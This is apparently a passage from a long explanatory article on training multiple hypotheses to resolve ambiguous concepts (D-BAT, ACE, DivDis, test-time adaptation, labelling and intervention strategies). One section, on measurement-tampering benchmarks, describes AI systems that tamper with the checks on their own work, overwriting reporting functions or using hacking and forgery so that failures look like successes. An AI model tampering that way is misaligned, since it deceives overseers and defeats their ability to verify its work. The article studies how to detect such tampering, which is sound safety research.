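The D-BAT experiments included images that joined a digit to an item of clothing or a vehicle, and in training both parts matched the label. They also used Camelyon17, the tumour-detection images from several hospitals, and Waterbirds, in which the background often matches the type of bird. The table gives accuracy on the test data for an ordinary model and for the better of two D-BAT models.

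| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, target inputs like the test data | D-BAT, target inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, with a misleading digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Vehicle, with a misleading digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

In the last column, the target images for the vehicle experiment showed animals and other objects instead of cars and trucks, and D-BAT gained only eight points. For Camelyon17, the target images came from a hospital that supplied neither the training data nor the test data, and most of the improvement remained. On a fifth task, recognising household objects in different visual styles, D-BAT made little difference to the accuracy of a single model.

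D-BAT can also make an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five of the CIFAR-10 image classes and used the other five as target data. They tested the ensembles on images from CIFAR-100, a different dataset. Many of the ordinary ensemble's predictions had a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's were below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar images was almost the same, at 92.0% for the ordinary ensemble and 91.2% for D-BAT.

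However, models can be trained to disagree too much. The linear model that starts from zero weights forbids any act with at least two of the three features. Suppose D-BAT uses it as h₁, the target data contain all six unseen patterns, and h₂ can represent any rule. The h₂ that fits the labels and disagrees with h₁ on every unseen pattern is the grue-like rule, which forbids acts with an odd number of features. The permission rule disagrees with h₁ on only two of the six patterns, so D-BAT's penalty favours the odd-number rule. A real network's bias toward simple rules and a small α would both make this outcome less likely.

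### ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train the heads to disagree on only part of the target data. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and "concept extrapolation" is Stuart Armstrong's term for extending a concept to new situations. The algorithm finds the inputs on which the heads already differ most and trains the heads to differ more confidently there.

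A disagreement group is a combination of labels in which at least two heads differ. Two heads, A and B, have two such groups, one in which A permits and B forbids, and one in which the reverse holds. The developer chooses a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of target inputs on which the candidate concepts disagree. Training then repeats these steps.

1. For every target input and every disagreement group, multiply the heads' probabilities to estimate how likely the input is to belong to the group.
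2. For each group, select the k inputs with the highest values.
3. Treat the group's labels as correct for those inputs, and calculate each head's error against them.
4. Add the heads' errors on the labelled source data, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

The bound determines k. With 1,000 unlabelled scenes, a bound of 0.1 and two groups of equal size, k is 1,000 × 0.1 ÷ 2, or 50 scenes per group. If a and b are the probabilities of "forbid" from heads A and B, the loss on the target data is

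(1/k) Σ [−ln(1 − a) − ln b] + (1/k) Σ [−ln a − ln(1 − b)].

The left sum covers the k scenes that A is most likely to permit and B to forbid, and the right sum covers the k scenes most likely to get the opposite combination. Daniels and colleagues made a new selection for each batch, typically of 64 target inputs, so a bound of 0.1 gave three inputs per group. They also started the bound at zero and raised it gradually, which let the heads learn the labelled data before the pressure to disagree reached full strength.

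In one update of the intrusion example, the batch has 20 target scenes and the bound is 0.1, so ACE selects one scene for each group. One scene involves a radio device, another involves an invited guest, and the other 18 involve burglars or couriers. The heads have learned the labelled cases but still differ slightly because of their random starting weights.

| Scene | A's probability of "forbid" | B's probability of "forbid" | A permits, B forbids | A forbids, B permits |
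|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio device | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.385 | 0.135 |
| Invited guest | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.140 | 0.390 |
| Burglar | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Courier | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.019 |

ACE selects the device for the group in which only B forbids, and the guest for the group in which only A forbids. It trains A to permit the device and forbid the guest, and B to do the reverse. If the heads could adjust their answers for each scene separately, one gradient step of size 1 on their scores would lower A's probability of forbidding the device from 0.45 to 0.34 and raise B's from 0.70 to 0.76. For the guest, A's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.69 and B's would fall from 0.35 to 0.28. As training continues, A's answers on these scenes come to match those of the crossing rule, and B's come to match those of the permission rule. The target term does not push the heads apart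 on burglars or couriers.

With the same probabilities, D-BAT's penalty would be about 3.0 for the burglar and 0.65 for the device. The penalty is largest where the predictors agree most confidently, including on familiar scenes where they should agree. On those scenes, it conflicts with fitting the source labels.

ACE needs the heads to differ at the start so that it can amplify the difference. If A and B gave identical probabilities, both groups would contain the same scenes, and the opposing labels would pull both heads towards a probability of 0.5. If the heads differ for a reason unrelated to any useful concept, ACE may amplify that difference instead.

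Daniels and colleagues give two reasons to expect ACE to learn sensible concepts. First, definite labels on the selected inputs make the heads more confident, which moves the boundaries between "forbid" and "permit" out of dense clusters of inputs and into the gaps between them. Citing the natural abstraction hypothesis, they assume that the boundaries of human concepts also tend to lie in such gaps. Second, ACE trains the heads together, whereas D-BAT has to train its first model before the others. When the network isn't strongly biased toward one concept, that first model may mix several, as the linear model with equal weights does.

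### What each method assumes about the mix rate

If the aim is to recover two particular concepts, a pair of heads that matches them perfectly should have the lowest possible loss. Daniels and colleagues work out when this holds for each method.

| Method | When the true concepts have the lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| DivDis | The concepts are statistically independent on the target data, which means a mix rate of 0.5 if each concept gives both labels equally often |
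| D-BAT | The mix rate is 1 |
| ACE | Each disagreement group is at least as common as the developer's bound for it |

The DivDis condition changes when the labels are uneven. If a share q₁ of target scenes is forbidden under one concept and a share q₂ under the other, the concepts are independent when the mix rate is q₁(1 − q₂) + (1 − q₁)q₂. For example, if 30% of the scenes are forbidden under the crossing concept and 60% under the lack-of-permission concept, the concepts are independent at a mix rate of 0.54.

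Suppose the true mix rate is only 0.1, so the two concepts disagree on 10% of target scenes. The correct pair of heads then has a mutual information of 0.37 when each label is equally common, and DivDis can lower this to zero by making the heads disagree on another 40% of the scenes. The source labels limit this extra disagreement on target scenes that resemble labelled ones, but have less influence on unfamiliar scenes where both concepts agree. D-BAT also encourages disagreement on all of the remaining 90%.

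A developer can make the same kind of mistake with ACE by setting the bound too high. With 1,000 scenes, a true mix rate of 0.1 and a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 250 scenes for each group, although only 50 belong there. It then trains the heads to disagree on the other 200 in each group, where the concepts agree.

Uneven groups cause a similar problem. If the target data contain 90 radio devices and 10 invited guests, the overall mix rate is still 0.1, but choosing 50 scenes for each group gives the guests' group 40 scenes that do not belong. Daniels and colleagues therefore use a variant that ranks all combinations of a scene and a group together and takes the top 100. The imbalance is greater in their celebrity photographs, where the concepts are hair colour and gender, and one kind of disagreement is 49 times as common as the other.

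A bound that is too low never gives the correct concepts a higher loss than another pair, but it helps less in finding them. At a true mix rate of 0.5, a bound of 0.1 directly pushes the heads to disagree on only 100 of the 500 disputed scenes in a batch of 1,000. With a bound of zero, ACE would be ordinary training, in which two identical heads can also reach the lowest loss.

Developers usually do not know the mix rate, because it depends on how concepts they have not yet identified apply to unlabelled inputs. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several bounds and comparing its loss on held-out inputs. While the bound is below the true mix rate, the heads can disagree enough on inputs where the concepts differ, so the loss should stay roughly constant. Once the bound exceeds the mix rate, the heads must also disagree on inputs where the concepts agree, so the loss should rise.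 The comparison gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on more realistic photographs. But the group used the true mix rates and test results to choose the threshold above which a loss counted as excessive, so the experiments do not show how well a developer without that information could choose a bound.

### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six data sets, each with two completely correlated concepts in the training data. The three simple ones were points on a grid, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to vehicles. The other three were birds with their backgrounds, hair colour with gender, and sentence pairs in which the presence of a negation word indicated whether the sentences contradicted each other. For each data set, they created target data with mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They trained two predictors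 per run and repeated each run with three seeds.

The metric was average accuracy on both concepts, minus that of ordinary training. With a bound of 0.1, ACE had the best results of any method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its absolute accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly at lower ones. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5, and D-BAT at 1. These results largely match the theory and suggest that none of the methods works well at every mix rate without adjustment.

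The possible improvement also depends on the mix rate. If both heads learn the same concept perfectly, their average accuracy on the two concepts is 1 − r/2, where r is the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.1 this is 95%, so finding the other concept can add at most five points, compared with 50 points at a mix rate of 1. A small gain at a low mix rate can therefore be close to the largest gain possible.

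The group used test labels to match each head to a concept, so the scores show only whether the set of heads contained both concepts. A developer would need separate information to tell which head had learned which concept. D-BAT trains one model at a time, so each of its models got half the batch size and half the training epochs, which may also have disadvantaged it in the comparison.

Two of the six authors, including Armstrong, work at the company Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and the paper describes ACE as patent pending. These financial interests are a reason to want independent tests, especially since the group also chose how to tune the competing methods.

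### Waterbirds with an incomplete correlation

Real training data may contain a few exceptions to a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, most training images show land birds against land and waterbirds against water, but some show the reverse. Daniels and colleagues trained two heads on these images, using the type of bird as the label for both. They then tested how well one head classified birds and the other classified backgrounds, again using test labels to match the heads to the concepts.

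Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background. A predictor that relies on backgrounds may have good average accuracy but fail on waterbirds photographed on land. The table gives percentages, with the spread across runs.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
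| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE's worst-group accuracy is 3.2 points higher than DivDis's, but this gap is well within the spread of the DivDis runs, so it is weak evidence that ACE recognises birds better. ACE's advantage in recognising backgrounds is much clearer, at nearly 18 points. This matters if the aim is to find every plausible concept, because the better a head has learned backgrounds, the more accurately it represents the rival concept.

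ACE's result also depended on the bound. With a bound of 0.1, its worst-group accuracy was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, and the difference was much smaller than the spread. A developer who chose the wrong bound could therefore have lost nearly all the benefit.

The low D-BAT score may reflect how difficult the method is to tune more than how well it can perform. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds, with a spread of only 0.2 points, compared with 60.2% here. The two groups tuned and selected their models differently. Daniels and colleagues note that choosing D-BAT models by their combined loss on held-out source and target data worked extremely poorly, so they used accuracy on held-out source data instead.

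In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained one head on labels for the background instead of the bird. D-BAT's average bird accuracy then rose to 89.6% and its worst-group accuracy to 50.3%. The researchers suggest that the background labels gave D-BAT's first model a cleaner concept to disagree with. ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.6%, and DivDis stayed at about 67%. A developer can supply such labels only after identifying the rival concept, the step these methods are meant to automate.

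### Adapting several copies of a model during use

Underspecification can also arise when a model adapts to new inputs after deployment. Test-time adaptation updates some of a trained model's weights using the unlabelled inputs it receives, such as photographs from a camera with a blurred lens. Many methods reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p ln p, where p is the predicted probability of a label and the sum covers all possible labels. Entropy falls as the model becomes more confident, whether its answers are right or wrong.

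Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran an existing adaptation method, DeYO, five times on ImageNet photographs with simulated zoom blur. The runs adapted to one image at a time and differed only in their random seeds. Their final entropies were nearly equal, from 0.241 to 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate, so a developer who chose among the runs by entropy would have picked one of the worst.

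Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the model together. The copies share most of their weights but have separate normalisation parameters, which rescale values inside the network. Each copy uses different optimiser settings, and together they minimise

(1/K) Σᵢ ℓ(X; θᵢ) + λΩ(Θ),

where K is the number of copies, ℓ is the entropy-based loss for the copy with parameters θᵢ on inputs X, and Ω is a penalty for being too similar. One version of Ω rewards differences between the copies' predictions. Another penalises similar input gradients, as in the earlier method by Teney and Abbasnejad, who are also authors of this paper. A third spreads the parameters themselves apart. The final prediction is the average over all the copies.

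The researchers tested these versions on 15 types of image corruption, again adapting to one image at a time. For a vision transformer, a type of network that divides images into patches, average accuracy was 60.6% with DeYO alone, 62.2% with an ensemble of copies that were not rewarded for making different predictions, and 63.4% with an ensemble that was. More than half of the improvement therefore came from averaging several copies. The reward made a larger difference on zoom blur, where accuracy was 38.4% with DeYO alone, 47.2% with the ensemble without the reward, and 54.8% with the reward.

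With ResNet-50, the gradient penalty raised average accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9%. Nearly two thirds of this gain came from images with simulated fog, where DeYO alone had given very uneven results. The method seems most useful when adapting a single model is unstable.

Averaging suits these tests because a blurred or foggy photograph still has one correct label, which all the copies are meant to predict. It is less suitable when the predictors represent different meanings of a prohibition. If a crossing head gives the radio device a 5% probability of being forbidden and a permission head gives it 95%, the average is 50%. That figure would alert a developer to the disagreement, but the developer would need the two separate answers to see what the disagreement is about.

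## Choosing between hypotheses, and what disagreement misses

Suppose training has produced one head that relies on crossing and another that relies on lack of permission. The developer still has to decide whether the AI system may use the radio device. They could label some of the scenes on which the heads differ, ask whoever wrote the prohibition what it meant, or let the system act only where both heads classify the action as allowed.

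### Labelling the disputed scenes

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis to choose between its heads with very few labels. For each target input, they add up the differences between the heads' predicted probabilities over all pairs of heads. A person labels the inputs with the largest totals, and the head that gets the most right becomes the final predictor. If the crossing head gives the radio device a 5% probability of being forbidden and the permission head gives it 95%, the total is 0.9. For a burglar the total is close to zero, so the person would not label one.

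Most of the DivDis experiments used 16 labels, but one label was enough to find the better head on the images that join a digit to a vehicle. On photographs of birds and celebrities with a complete correlation in the training data, DivDis with four target labels had better worst-group accuracy than two other methods with 128. One of those methods added the labelled photographs to the ordinary training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. Both had to learn the right feature from the labels, whereas DivDis only had to pick between two finished predictors. DivDis had also trained on unlabelled target photographs, which the other methods did not use.

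A developer can also label randomly chosen inputs, even before training the heads, but the heads will agree on most of them. At a mix rate of 10%, a random set of 16 scenes contains no disputed scene about 19% of the time.

Inspecting the heads can sometimes replace labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On one training image, it showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels were about vehicles could then choose the right head. This would be harder for a feature such as permission, which has no specific location in an image.

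DivDis helped less on the chest X-ray task involving drains. Among patients without a drain, it raised the AUC from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737.

### How many answers it takes

In the intrusion example, 64 rules fit the original labels. Labeling any unseen pattern of features eliminates half of the remaining rules, so six labels leave only one. Fewer than six cannot always be enough, because five yes/no answers have only 32 possible combinations. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove the same limit for causal models. Any learner that uses yes/no answers to tell apart C groups of candidates needs at least log₂ C tests in the worst case, rounded up.

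Six labels are few, but there are only six unseen patterns, so the developer has to label all of them. Preferring some rules lowers the minimum but can mean that a label splits the remaining rules unevenly. The minimum for the 18 consistent rules is five labels, but no single label can split them in half. A label for the device, for example, splits them 13 to 5.

Real labels can be even less informative, because a scene has many more than three features. If the developer permits one visit by a dinner guest, a network could fit that label by learning that permission matters, that visits are acceptable in the evening, or that they are acceptable when there is food on the table. Labellers also make mistakes. If a labeller is wrong about one disputed scene in ten, using a single label to choose between two opposing heads gives the wrong one 10% of the time. Using the majority of five labels gives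 the wrong one less than 1% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

With only two heads, one correct label is enough to choose between them. But the heads cover only two of the 64 rules, and the intended rule may be neither.

### The smallest test that separates two hypotheses

Some questions are easier to answer than others, so a developer may care about how hard each question is as well as how many there are. Khanzadeh and colleagues define the separation cost of two causal models as the lowest cost of any intervention on which the models give different answers. An intervention changes part of an input, or sets a value inside the system, to see how the output responds.

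1. Keep every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two candidates give different answers.
3. Carry out the intervention on the real system, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining candidate agrees with it on all interventions within the limit. The developer can check the stopping condition without knowing which model is true.

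The group tested this on networks that read three coloured digits, using ten images for each network. Changing a digit's hue carried a penalty equal to the size of the change, and swapping a large digit for a small one carried a penalty of 1. For the 15 networks that the candidate models were built to represent, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total penalty of 4.0. The total was 5.3 when interventions were chosen at random from those that separated some candidates, and 33.9 when they were chosen at random from all interventions. Most of the reduction therefore came from testing only where the candidates disagreed.

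In the intrusion example, the distance between two cases can be measured by the number of features that differ. The developer could start with the burglar who searches a bedroom and ask what the label would be if the resident had requested the search. With this single change, the crossing rule and the permission rule give different labels. The number of changes needed can depend on the starting case. Suppose one rule forbids acts with all three features and another forbids acts with any two. Getting different labels from them takes two changes to the courier's delivery but only one to the burglary. Small changes to a familiar case also make the question easier for a person to understand.

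Finding the lowest-cost test can be slow. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a separating test exists within a cost limit is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all large problems. Their guarantee does not cover interventions beyond the limit, where the surviving models may still disagree.

### Asking which concept was meant

*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, retells an old fable about a neural network trained to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. A person looking at the photographs might have asked whether the labels referred to the tanks or to the weather. The article calls this noticing an inductive ambiguity, which means seeing that someone could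 have chosen the same examples to convey more than one idea.

Asking about borderline cases of a single idea, by contrast, can refine that idea without testing it against alternatives. Suppose the network identifies tanks by brightness and, to find the exact threshold, shows the user random pixel patterns of intermediate brightness. The user correctly labels them all "not tanks", which raises the threshold so that only very bright pictures count as tanks. Similarly, a system that uses crossing as its criterion might query the user about a foot on a lawn, a shared hallway and an open porch. The answers would refine its concept of a boundary, but none of the questions would cover the radio device.

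Arbital suggests several ways to look for an alternative to the learned concept. One is to generate new examples of the concept and check whether a classifier can distinguish them from real ones. If the network had learned only brightness, the generated pictures would contain no tanks, and the classifier could tell them apart from the real pictures. Another is to block the learned concept and train again, which resembles D-BAT.

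Asking the developer a question in words can also settle more than asking for a yes/no label, because the developer can answer with a definition that picks out a single rule. But somebody first has to describe the hypotheses, because a network's heads do not come with descriptions. A developer who looks at a few scenes that a head forbids may describe it wrongly, so the question should include some of the disputed scenes.

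A commenter on the article argues that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what people would say about two proposed classifications, and that the main problem is getting the system to care about the answer. Another commenter replies that a system may be using the same kind of induction to learn what a "user" is and what users want, so its designers can't assume that it has already solved the problem. The first commenter agrees that designers would have to consider carefully how early inferences support later ones.

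### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

A system can also avoid choosing between heads by permitting an action only if every head permits it. With the crossing and permission heads, it would refuse to use the radio device until somebody settled the question. It would also refuse to enter a home as an invited guest, because the crossing head forbids that.

This is safer than trusting one head, but learners that abstain are guaranteed to make no errors only if they answer just when all the rules that fit the data agree. Suppose the developer meant the rule to depend on exposure alone. A householder might agree to a camera in the street that broadcasts everything the family does indoors. Both heads permit the broadcast because nobody crosses a boundary and the householder has given permission, but the intended rule forbids it.

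Adding heads makes such a gap less likely but makes the system refuse more often. If two heads each permit half of the target scenes independently, as DivDis encourages, the scenes that both permit make up 25% of the total. With four fully independent heads that each permit half, the scenes that all four permit would make up only about 6%. Some of those refusals would occur because the heads were trained to disagree rather than because of real doubt about the prohibition.

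### A test on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder test of whether a detector has learned the right concept. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates the checks on its work so that a bad result looks good. Overseers have a trusted set of simple examples in which all the measurements are correct, so the task succeeds exactly when every measurement reports success. They also have an untrusted set in which some successes are fake, but they don't know which.

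Each example in the Diamond in a Vault data set is a short computer program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and code representing a protector and a robber then acts on the list. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has overwritten the functions that report the other two measurements. The training data include 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake successes.

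The other data set, Generated Stories, contains stories by GPT-4 about AI systems with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank, and reading the transaction records. GPT-4 also labelled whether the company would really have the money. Some of the systems in the stories earn their profit by hacking or forgery, so a detector can't just look for suspicious behaviour.

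Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on both data sets, using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters and eight seeds. They treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled, ignoring their measurements. They assumed that the measurements report success whenever the task has succeeded, so the two concepts can differ only when the measurements report success but the task has failed. They trained ACE to find these cases. The same assumption let them choose a head without any target labels, because the intended head is the one that predicts failure where the heads disagree.

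They scored each detector by its AUC for ranking real successes above fake ones. The best on both data sets was probing for evidence of tampering, a specialised method that also uses the untrusted measurements, which can contradict each other when an attempt at tampering fails. It scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault and clearly beat the simpler baselines on Generated Stories. DivDis also beat those baselines on both data sets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

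Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE might be more useful against a system that tampers too skilfully to leave contradictory measurements. But their bound of 0.1 was close to the actual share of fake successes, and a real overseer would not know that share. The scores also depend on details of the set-up. Roger and colleagues had reported lower scores for the specialised method, 0.95 and 0.86, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that initial weights and data order explain the difference.

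The test also doesn't show which concept a detector has learned. The validation set for Diamond in a Vault omits programs in which the diamond is safe but somebody has tampered with a measurement, so a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering can both get a perfect score. Roger and colleagues accept this because either detector could remove the incentive to tamper. A developer who needed to know whether the diamond was there would have to test the detector on the omitted programs.

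### When the hypotheses are inadequate

These methods can fail before anyone chooses a hypothesis. If the developer collected the target data before the radio device existed, the data may contain no scene that separates crossing from lack of permission. A monitor that flags inputs unlike both the source and target data could reveal the problem once the system is in use. The developer could then add the new scenes to the target data and retrain, as long as the system waits before acting. Before deployment, the developer has to rely on invented scenes.

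The heads may also disagree about something irrelevant. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's heads can rely on unrelated features as long as they fit the source labels. For example, two heads might treat the radio device differently depending on whether it is in a van. Labels for the disputed scenes should reveal this, because each head would be right only about half the time. A small number of labels could still mislead the developer. With 16, one of two opposing heads would get at least 12 right by luck about 8% of the time. Daniels and colleagues suggest a penalty that keeps the network's representations of source and target inputs similar, which might discourage heads from using features that only distinguish the two sets.

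Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how much DivDis and D-BAT depend on the unlabelled data and the network. They scored each method by its best hypothesis, so their results do not depend on how a developer chooses between hypotheses. On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, each method did best at the mix rate that the later analysis by Daniels and colleagues would predict. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other mix rates.

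Using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on photographs of birds and household objects. The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. With the training data fixed, Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabelled data that made a fully connected network generalise while a ResNet-18 did no better than chance, or the reverse. A developer could check whether these choices matter by repeating the procedure with other pretrained models and other samples of target scenes. If the hypotheses disagree on different scenes in different runs, the developer can pool the hypotheses from all the runs before asking for labels.

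Adding more heads to the same network is a less reliable solution. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from training more than two hypotheses. Lee and colleagues did find an improvement on the images made of four blocks, where going from two heads to four raised accuracy on the house number from 66.5% to 75.1%. But accuracy on the photographed object, the hardest block to learn, rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely better than guessing.

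If no head has learned the intended concept, labels cannot select it. When Lee and colleagues used their labelling procedure to choose between two members of an ordinary ensemble on the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was only 36%, compared with 82% for DivDis. Checking only where candidates disagree can miss this failure. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested three networks that processed one digit by a route missing from every candidate model. When the tests could also set the network's internal values and the cost limit was 1, 97% of runs ended with an invalid guarantee. The candidates all made the same wrong prediction about one of those values, so the procedure never tested it.

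Random tests can reveal such an error. Twenty of them exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees. If all the heads are wrong on a share ρ of inputs, a developer needs about 3/ρ random labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. That is 60 labels if the share is 5%, but 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Because heads can share errors, as reward models do, the developer should also label some scenes on which every head agrees. An error found this way shows that the developer needs new hypotheses, and the label can help train them.

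Finally, people may be unable to judge the new case. Roger and colleagues withhold the untrusted set's true labels during training because the set represents actions that overseers do not understand. If labellers are missing facts, such as whether a program has removed the diamond, better tools or more time may help. If well-informed labellers still disagree about the radio device, someone may have to decide the case, as with Hart's toy car, and the system can refuse to act until they do.

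### Whether repeated sampling exposes ambiguity

Training several models to disagree is expensive, so developers often look for ambiguity by giving one language model the same instruction several times. They expect the answers to differ if the instruction has several meanings. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this expectation on versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, whose task descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They ran each model's programs on the same test inputs and counted programs as indistinguishable if all their outputs matched.

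The table gives the percentage of tasks for which all of a model's programs were indistinguishable, with 10 samples and then with 25.

| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8 / 52.6 | 66.1 / 59.5 | 64.6 / 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3 / 43.9 | 56.1 / 48.4 | 57.1 / 50.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0 / 23.8 | 50.3 / 43.4 | 57.4 / 50.0 |

At ten samples, the share ranged from 50% to 73%, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. Sampling did detect some of the ambiguity, since programs for the altered tasks differed from each other more, on average, than programs for the original tasks. Differences between samples are therefore a useful warning that an instruction may be ambiguous, but agreement is weak evidence that it is clear.

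Agreement is harmless if the model has found the intended meaning, but for 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten programs agreed and none was correct. The same problem can occur in unaltered tasks. In one MBPP task, the program must find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer. A program can follow a reasonable reading of the description and still be marked wrong, because the tests reflect an intention that the description does not fully state.

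Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks a clarifying question whenever its sampled programs differ. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs and questions, and a language model that knew the intended program answered them. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% for the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question. Some questions also missed the main error, because when two wrong programs differed only on an unusual input, the question was about that input. Arbital's network similarly asks about levels of brightness when the user meant tanks.

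Taking more samples helps, but at a cost. If n samples all give the same interpretation, a developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a different one on the next attempt is at most ε, where

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1%, n is about 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing that many samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task. Making the sampling more random costs nothing extra, and with GPT-4.1-mini it lowered the share of original MBPP tasks with consistently wrong programs from 15.1% to 10.3%.

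All three models date from 2025, and the results may not carry over to newer models or to large software projects. The alterations also had much less effect on two other sets of tasks whose descriptions included examples of inputs and outputs. But with any model, the formula covers only interpretations that the model is likely to produce. If a language model almost always interprets "intrusion" as requiring a crossing, 300 answers about the radio device may all permit the device, even if the developer meant something else.
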